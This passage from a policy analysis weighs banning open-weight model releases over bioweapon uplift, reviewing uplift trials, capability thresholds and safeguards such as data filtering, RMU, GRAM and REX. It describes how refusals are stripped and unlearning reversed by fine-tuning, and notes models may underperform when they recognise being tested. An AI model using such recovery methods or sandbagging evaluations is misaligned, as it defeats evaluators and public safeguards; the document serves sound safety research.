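3. A second group used only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Both worked for one day.
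4. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They judged accuracy, completeness and the chance that each step would succeed.
5. The researchers compared first-day plans made with and without the model, which shows how much it helps someone start from scratch. They also compared the first group's two drafts to see how much it helps someone improve an existing plan.

The comparison of drafts did not include a group that revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement might come from having another day to work.

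These trials can overstate uplift if a plan impresses the graders but would fail in a laboratory. They can also miss uplift, because volunteers have a day or two and a real attacker may have months. Small trials are especially unreliable. When Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a trial of 20 people, 17 scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of all the points in the Kimi group. Without that person, the two models would have looked much closer.

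Even with a numerical cutoff, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. In its trials, Anthropic treated a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the comparison group. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic published no margin of error, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be noise. They add that a model may perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

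**Expert judgement** is needed to turn these results into an estimate of real danger. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Suppose an attack had only three stages, and a novice had a 50% chance of planning it properly and a 10% chance of succeeding at each of two laboratory stages. The overall chance would be 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would only double this to 1%. If it also raised the chance at one laboratory stage to 50%, the overall chance would be 5%.

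This is why excellent answers about planning may matter less than modest help with lab work. But simply multiplying the chances of success at each stage can understate the risk. If an attacker can obtain a pathogen in several ways, the chance of getting through that stage is higher than the chance for any one of them. Experts also can't check their estimates against past cases, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Cautious experts may overestimate the chances, while a developer's own experts may underestimate them because their employer wants to release the model.

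Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support a numerical threshold for biological capability. They found no test that is still hard enough for current models, accepted across the field and broad enough to cover a whole biological attack. This is a serious problem for a ban, because the law could not simply name a test and a score.

The verdict therefore often depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Anthropic also decided provisionally, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CB-1. Google DeepMind put Gemini 3 Pro below its threshold, although *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model reached the company's early-warning level and received precautionary protections. A company can be this cautious when the consequence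 is an extra filter, but developers will demand stronger proof if the consequence is a ban on publication.

### Testing what a misuser could make

A test of a hosted model can include the host's filters. For open weights, the tester needs to know what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the difficulty of measuring an open-weight model's potential for misuse. CAISI, a US government centre, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers but left the model's trained refusals in place. It therefore described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

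Refusals can also lower a model's score below its actual capability. Beam refused 4.9% of one set of advanced biology questions, and its accuracy was 37.9% overall and 39.8% on the questions it answered. The difference was small because the set consisted mostly of harmless questions. A model that refused half of a virology test could not score above 50%, even if it could have answered every question correctly. Someone who removed the refusals to misuse the model would find it much more capable than its score indicated.

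A proper test of an open-weight model would remove its refusals and fine-tune it on relevant biology, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. The test would also give the model search and laboratory software and allow repeated attempts.

Someone still has to decide how much effort testers should put into fine-tuning the model. A tester with two weeks and a few rented chips may miss what a well-funded group could achieve, while one with specialist data and a large budget may produce a model that no lone attacker could. Overestimating a lone attacker matters less than it seems, because one capable group can share its modified model with everyone. Better fine-tuning methods may also appear after the model has passed its tests and the developer has released it.

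### The tutor under different rules

Suppose the company trained its biotechnology tutor with 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Beam's first stage used. The tutor scores 50% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. In an uplift trial, novices with a search engine average 20 points out of 100 for their plans, and novices with the tutor average 30. Experts also agree that the tutor's explanations are as good as an experienced university teacher's.

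| Rule for banning publication | The tutor's result | May the company publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations in training | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| A higher virology score than the experts' 21.1% | 50% | No |
| At least double the points of the search-engine group | 1.5 times | Yes |
| Teaches as well as an educator with a PhD | Experts say it does | No |

The uplift rule could also produce the opposite result for the same tutor. If the tester removed the tutor's refusals and fine-tuned it on laboratory manuals, novices might earn 42 points, or 2.1 times the baseline, and the company could not publish. But if the comparison group used an equally good open-weight tutor instead of a search engine, both groups might earn 42 points. The test would then measure no uplift, and the company could lawfully publish.

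If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a much larger model for programmers but left most biology out of the training data, the compute rule would ban the model's publication, but the other three rules probably would not.

These rules would work better in sequence than as alternatives. A regulator could use compute and a short set of biology questions to decide which models needed closer study, and ban publication only after an uplift trial and expert review. It would have to give the questions to smaller models too, or it would miss a small model that could teach biology well. The sequence would still have the weaknesses of the uplift trial, but it would avoid banning a model just for being large or answering virology questions well.

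### Knowledge that serves students and attackers

Much of the knowledge that makes the tutor useful is dual-use, meaning it would also help someone trying to do harm. If a doctoral student asks why a virus won't grow in her cell cultures, much of the answer would also help an attacker who has the same problem with a different virus.

Marshall and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, try to separate the most dangerous part of biology from the rest. Their BioTIER benchmark has 542 questions in three groups:

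- 249 concern the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. They want models to refuse these for general users and developers to leave the material out of training data.
- 149 concern research with legitimate uses and a notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses. They would let verified scientists have the answers.
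- 144 concern harmless biology, including general questions about alarming subjects. Models should always answer these.

They describe the boundary between dangerous and harmless knowledge as "a gradient, not a solid line". Models can err by explaining too much to an attacker or by refusing a student's ordinary questions.

For the middle group, a company that hosts the tutor could answer a university virologist's question about engineering viruses and refuse the same question from an anonymous account. If it published the weights, it would have to choose between making the tutor less useful to virologists and letting it also help strangers with dual-use methods.

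Capability tests don't solve this problem. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers practical skills that researchers need every day, so a ban based on its scores would include models that are good tutors. A ban based only on the most dangerous topics would be fairer to students, but it might miss a model that could teach an attacker everything except the last few steps.

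### Are models above the lower thresholds already downloadable?

Government institutes have published much more about hacking than about biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, covers only cyber capabilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers only cyber tasks, and found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable at them as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on hacking, software, general science and mathematics.

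CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted against GLM-5.2 as much as a correct one. The result shows that the model will answer such questions, but not whether its answers are useful.

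General science scores are a poor way to fill the gap, because two models could tie on them while differing greatly in practical virology. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic applies its protections against biological misuse by novices, got 90.9%.

The most relevant independent evidence comes from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High, and Anthropic treats Opus 4.7 as over CB-1. Both companies had applied these labels to earlier models since 2025, so a model a few months behind could easily belong in the same category.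 But the article combines cyber and biology, and the gap in biology alone might be larger.

A year earlier, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) already could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its yellow zone, the middle of three risk levels, for biological and chemical dangers.

Reflection's results are more detailed. On the text part of the Virology Capabilities Test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, all more than twice the experts' 21.1%. However, Reflection is a developer rather than an independent tester, and high scores for its rivals would make it easier to argue that publishing Beam adds little risk. None of these evaluations covers MiMo, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

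If a model crosses a lower threshold whenever its developer cannot rule out serious help to novices, models above it can probably already be downloaded. GLM-5.2 is the strongest candidate, because the evidence on it includes an independent biology test. Reflection's figures make DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 plausible candidates too. If a regulator had to prove that novices can get much further towards a weapon with the model than without it, none of these evaluations would be enough. In Reflection's small trial, eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, which suggests that it did not help most of them much.

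## How much would such a model help someone cause mass harm?

The argument for a ban rests mostly on biological weapons, because a contagious agent could kill people far from where an attacker released it. The best public evidence is a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI models did not measurably help beginners complete the main steps of making a virus. But the models seemed to help with some individual steps, and newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held those beginners back.

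### From intention to attack

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. One reason, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. Amodei fears that AI will give malicious people of ordinary ability the expertise they lack.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe a chain that starts with a malicious intention. The attacker has to turn it into an idea, then a design, then a living organism, which he must grow, test and release. In general terms, he needs to get through five stages:

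| Stage | What stands in the way | What advice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The relevant science is technical and scattered | A lot, since models are good at finding and explaining information |
| Materials | Cost, the law and suppliers' checks | Something, although a supplier still has to sell to the attacker |
| Laboratory skill | Lack of practice, and experiments that fail for unclear reasons | Disputed |
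| Production | Making enough of the agent and keeping it stable | Planning and troubleshooting, but not the physical work |
| Release | Engineering problems and the risk of getting caught | Unknown; none of the trials described below tested it |

Sceptics emphasise how many things have to go right. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with research, planning and finding materials, but the remaining work is physical and demands experience. She gives the example of a seven-step plan in which each step has a 50% chance of working, so the whole plan has less than a 1% chance. She argues that the odds stay extremely low even if a model helps with some of the steps.

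The arithmetic is right, but both sides can use it. If a model raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the plan would go from 0.8% to about 4.6%. The attacker would still most likely fail, but would be nearly six times as likely to succeed.

The example also gives the attacker only one try at each step. With three tries per step, each with the same 50% chance, he would complete the plan 39% of the time. Real attempts cost money and may attract attention, and a person who doesn't understand why he failed may simply repeat the mistake. The biotechnology tutor could be most dangerous at this point, because explaining why an experiment failed is one of the things it does best.

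### Plans on paper

In the first studies, researchers asked people to plan an attack but not to do any laboratory work. In 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots for this planning, and the researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group worked with only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had helped.

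Two studies from 2024 compared people using the internet alone with people who also had a language model. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 45 people with varying experience of biology and AI to these conditions, and the groups with a model did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half undergraduates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of this research by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes the improvement as mild at most and not statistically significant.

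Peppin and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded in 2025 that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. That was a reasonable reading of these studies, but they are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models. A study of 45 people can also easily miss a moderate effect. RAND's researchers did not rule out that later models would help more.

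### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested this question in a laboratory with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Their tasks together represented the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

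The organisers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 had internet access and the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers taught them safety and some general techniques for using AI, but gave them no protocols and did not show them how to use the equipment. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

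The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

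The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

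After seeing these results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that a novice with a model would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling, although they estimated about an 86% chance of at least some benefit.

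Multiplying 1.4 by itself for every task an attacker has to complete would be a mistake, because the same analysis gave 1.32 for finishing all three core tasks, no higher than for a single task. One likely reason is that people who completed one task tended to complete the others. Sceptics who multiply together small chances of success at each step face the same problem, because a talented attacker would have better odds at every step.

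### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from models when they worked entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten had backgrounds outside science and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

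The odds that a novice answered correctly were 4.16 times as high with models as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The share of correct answers rose by a smaller factor, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts without AI averaged 22.2%, though they had at most half an hour for each question.

In one long virology task, however, the models made no clear difference. Participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Every participant had received the most important scientific paper on the subject, and the researchers suspect that finding it would otherwise have been a large part of the work. If so, a model is less useful to an attacker who already has the right documents. This result is less reliable than the others because some of the models refused to help and the researchers accidentally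 left out part of the instructions.

The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The researchers infer that participants were not using the models as well as they could, and suspect that some relied on them too little. If so, people might get better results from the same models with practice. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

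Developers have run their own trials, mostly on planning. Anthropic reported minor uplift from Claude 3 in 2024 but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant. Its 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4. Scores later nearly doubled with Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. The developers' results are worth taking seriously as warnings, but the trials are too small and too different from one another to combine into one estimate.

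### Why both results can hold

The laboratory trial and the computer-based study used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Differences between the models therefore can't explain much of the difference in results.

One explanation is that a score of 17%, though much better than 5%, still means most of the answers are wrong. A novice taking a test gets credit for each correct answer regardless of the others, but in a laboratory one bad decision can ruin weeks of correct work.

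Novices are also poor at noticing bad advice. In the computer-based study, participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely sure of an answer. Joe Torres, a researcher on the laboratory trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

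Model errors hurt participants most in the DNA assembly task. They had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before starting the physical work, and models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials. Of the 22 steps, completing this task was the only one at which the internet group did better than the group using models.

Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the right ones. In November 2026, a closer analysis by SecureBio and RAND (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*) found that many of these participants had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method to join them.

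That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. This is about twice the success rate you get by assuming that all 56 started with the right pieces. If everyone who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12.

That is probably too optimistic, because the people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. The 41% also covers only people who had models, so it does not measure how much better they would have done than the internet group. Even so, poor laboratory skill is a less convincing explanation for the result, because more than half of those who ordered materials had a plan that could not have worked.

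### What neither study tested

Nobody in either study tried to make a weapon. Participants in the laboratory trial were given a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, so they did not have to find a supplier, build a laboratory or hide their work. They completed the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one continuous project. Neither study tested large-scale production or release.

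These omissions could make the results look either more or less worrying than they should. An attacker would face obstacles the students did not, but might have years rather than eight weeks, money to buy help, and a much stronger reason to keep going.

The participants may not have been the people who would gain most, either. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but almost all their participants were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about people with biology degrees.

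An organised group could also divide the work, and one member with laboratory experience might supply the skill the others lack. An insider at a laboratory might need only a little advice, since he already has access to equipment and materials. No large public trial has measured uplift for people like these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects such trials to be much harder to run than trials with novices (METR, 2026). One of its researchers helped run the laboratory trial.

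### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words, such as how to handle fragile cells or tell by looking whether they are healthy. If making a weapon depends on this kind of skill, a beginner who learns from a model's text may still be far from succeeding.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The laboratory trial gives this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

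Scientists at SecureBio think this argument lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate how long it takes to learn each of them:

- Basic manual techniques take days with supervision, or weeks without it.
- Carrying out a full procedure reliably takes weeks to months, as does recognising common failures.
- Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions takes months to years.
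- Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented takes years.

Chan and colleagues observe that thousands of students, including teenagers, learn basic laboratory work every year. More controversially, they claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only these skills, so attackers' inexperience would not protect the public for long. They also cite an analysis which argues that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

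The laboratory trial contains evidence for both sides. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because the work relies on practised judgement, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence. The need for basic hands-on skill therefore seems to be a weaker barrier than sceptics often suggest, while connecting many steps and recovering from failures remains hard.

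The main disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project would need. A patient beginner with correct instructions might get a long way if basic skills are enough, but if the project regularly fails in ways that no document explains, the beginner needs either years of experience or a model that can diagnose the failures. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because publicly demonstrating that a particular route is simple would also help attackers.

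### How far the results apply to late-2026 models

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026. Reflection's trial with Kimi K3 used a recent model but was too small to show much. The indirect evidence suggests that current models would help more than those of mid-2025, but it doesn't show how much more.

Models now give better answers to practical questions. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in 2025 that o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the average of virologists working in their own specialities. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes in the laboratory trial and cope better with badly written questions, which matters particularly for novices because they don't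 know what to ask.

But the newest models still make many mistakes in realistic laboratory planning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published procedure for their own experiment, and asked nine models to make similar changes. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The tasks cover ordinary biology, so they don't measure the ability to make weapons. But an attacker whose equipment differed from what a published procedure called for would need the same kind of help.

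The 2025 trial remains relevant to open-weight models because several current ones are probably about as capable in biology as the models it tested. GLM-5.2, for example, scored higher on the text part of the virology test than o3 did on the full test, although the two scores are not directly comparable. The trial also ran without the classifiers that hosted services use to catch dangerous requests, and an open-weight model would lack those too. If the results carry over, publishing the weights of a model at that level would give a novice modest help with laboratory work. The results are much weaker evidence about the stronger models that a new ban would cover.

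Better trials would take time. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards. METR notes that this approach fails for irreversible releases, including published weights. Developers need the evidence before such a release, when they usually have the least of it.

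### From a good teacher to a likelier attack

Suppose the biotechnology tutor is excellent and its developer publishes the weights. The tutor would make a mass-casualty attack more likely only if someone who wants to commit one is held back by a lack of knowledge or skill that it can supply. It would make little difference to a person who can't get the materials, or to an expert who already knows what it teaches. It would matter most to someone with money, patience and some training who would otherwise give up after repeated failures.

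The tutor's advice would also have to be right at the steps where he is most likely to fail, or wrong in ways he could notice and correct. If the tutor explained genetics perfectly but chose the wrong materials, he would still fail, as many of the trial's participants did. He would then have to complete production and release, either with the tutor's help or because those stages proved easier than sceptics believe.

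The effect on the public depends on how many such people there are. If 200 people seriously attempted an attack over the next ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of them would succeed would be about one in 50. If the tutor made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about one in 36.

But if the tutor also made the project seem achievable, so that 1,000 people tried, and raised each person's chance of success to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of attacks in the decade would be one. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. Uplift trials can improve estimates of how likely a person who tries is to succeed, but not of how many more people would try.

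## Can safeguards survive once the weights are published?

Downloaded weights do not include a hosted service's filters and account checks. People who have the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of models with their refusals removed. A ban would prevent much less harm if developers could remove the dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it.

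Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models rather than train them to withhold it. The method with the best evidence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. It has withstood longer retraining than earlier methods had, but the model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. It also doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing text.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

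O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from all the data and others from a filtered version. The filter had two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
2. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected the hazardous ones.

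For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the second step and dropped every document that the search had flagged. For a shorter final stage, they tried filtering without the second step, which removed 9.4% of the documents, and with it, which removed 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested what the models still knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the standard questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version that hid the options. With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, filtering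 lowered scores, but by less than the best methods applied after training.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous subjects. The models remained resistant throughout the 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

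This was a long test by the standards of the field, but each attempt took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think high-quality hazardous text may be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous documents would take more expertise to write. Those requirements might stop a lone attacker, but not a well-funded group.

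The effect of filtering on a model's knowledge of ordinary biology is only partly known. The team reports no net loss outside biology and only minor effects on its general tests, which included high-school and college biology. But it left virology and medical genetics out of those tests because they overlap with the hazardous material, so the results don't show how much help a virology student would lose. The loss could be large, because the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and a list that flags "pathogen" would also catch papers on crop diseases and hospital hygiene. They expect better filters to reduce this problem.

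They also trained the models on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten to be wrong. This added no clear protection and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer can also let a model learn everything and then try to make the dangerous part hard to use or recover. One technique, circuit breaking, trains the finished model on harmful and harmless text to scramble its internal processing of the harmful text while preserving how it processes the rest. Another technique disturbs the model's internal processing to force out harmful answers, then trains the model to withstand the disturbance. A more ambitious approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights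 until the simulated attack fails.

O'Brien and colleagues applied the first two techniques to their own 6.9-billion-weight model. Before anyone tampered with the model, circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge slightly more than filtering did on the multiple-choice questions, and both had only minor effects on general ability. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could restore the dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

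They did not test the simulated-attack approach, which is resource-intensive and delicate to run. They cite earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge such criticisms but think it is far too early to dismiss these methods.

The same weakness appears in larger models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model's weights to remove knowledge. One of the strongest, RMU, also scrambles the processing of hazardous text. It cut the WMDP-Bio score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, from 83.2% to 44.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed, and the score rose to 78.3%.

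RMU did no measurable harm to Qwen3.5's general knowledge, with a score of 82.4% both before and after. The rebound suggests that this was because RMU left most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Modular training lets the model learn dangerous material but tries to store it in a part that the developer can delete. The research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei cited in Anthropic's July post is of this kind. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the method, which they call GRAM:

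1. Before training, the developer adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, throughout the model. There is one set for each hazardous subject, such as virology.
2. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn as usual.
3. When it trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The virology module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only some of the time.
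4. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can delete it before publishing the weights.

With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. A company could keep the virology module for approved laboratories that use its hosted service, and publish a version without it.

The researchers trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights on web text, computer code and scientific papers. To compare the sizes, they kept the virology module and deleted the modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. At every size, this worked about as well as never training on those three subjects. At 800 million weights they also tested versions without the virology module, and on average deletion again came close to filtering subjects out of the training data. They measured a model's knowledge by finding how far through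 training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well.

The smallest experiment used a 26-million-weight model trained on children's stories. With the modules for certain story topics deleted, the model predicted stories on those topics as well as an ordinary model 77% of the way through training. Filtering those topics out of the training data gave 78%. A little retraining on the missing topics raised these figures to 86% and 87%, while a model treated with an unlearning method recovered to 98%.

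These percentages are high because a model can predict much of a story about aliens from its general knowledge of English. They show that GRAM closely approximates filtering, but not that either method leaves a model without the targeted knowledge.

GRAM also works better than filtering when data is badly labelled. When the researchers removed half the labels at random, a filtered model reached 85% on the hazardous subjects because it learned from everything the filter had missed. GRAM reached only 60%. This could be an advantage in practice because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly, but real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be random.

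The retraining test was much weaker than the one O'Brien's team ran in *Deep Ignorance*. For the larger models, Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens from each hazardous subject, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien's team. They expect that a more determined attacker would recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

They also found that removal worked better as models grew, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects removed from them. A ban's capability threshold is also absolute, so a very large model could be much worse at virology than its full version and still be above the threshold.

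The models predicted general text almost as well as normal. But the researchers didn't test whether the models could answer a student's questions, so it is unclear how much their usefulness for ordinary biology suffered. It is also unknown whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, no Claude model uses GRAM, and the company isn't sure that any ever will.

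### Adding removable parts to a finished model

GRAM has to begin before a model's training does, so it can't help with models that already exist. Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory developed REX, a method for finished models. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small groups of weights called experts and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

REX adds eight new experts to each such layer, copied from the existing experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and the model has to handle general text without them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the rest of the model.

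The researchers tested REX on Qwen3.5, on Intern-S2, and on Gemma 4, which has 26 billion weights. These were the WMDP-Bio scores:

| Model | Original | New experts deleted, then RMU | The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the new experts restored, then deleted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
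| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the results in the last column. There, the developer does all the fine-tuning before release, with new experts in place to absorb any hazardous knowledge, and then deletes those experts. Someone who downloads the published model does not have them to put back. The second-to-last column is closer to that person's situation, and it shows that ordinary fine-tuning, without any life-science data, restored between half and two-thirds of the points that REX had removed. Deliberate retraining on hazardous text would presumably restore more.

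After fine-tuning, the scores for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to 62.9% and 64.3%, their levels after the researchers deleted the experts and before they applied RMU. The fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU without restoring most of the knowledge deleted with the experts. Gemma 4 fits this pattern less well, because its score stayed well below the 70.2% it had after deletion alone.

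REX also provides the clearest figures on how much ordinary biology knowledge is lost when hazardous knowledge is removed. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, but accounted for 57% to 75% of the points lost. On these subjects, Intern-S2 scored 85.8% when the researchers used only RMU and 68.2% when they also moved and deleted the experts. The more thorough method therefore removed a lot of ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

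### Small experiments and leading models

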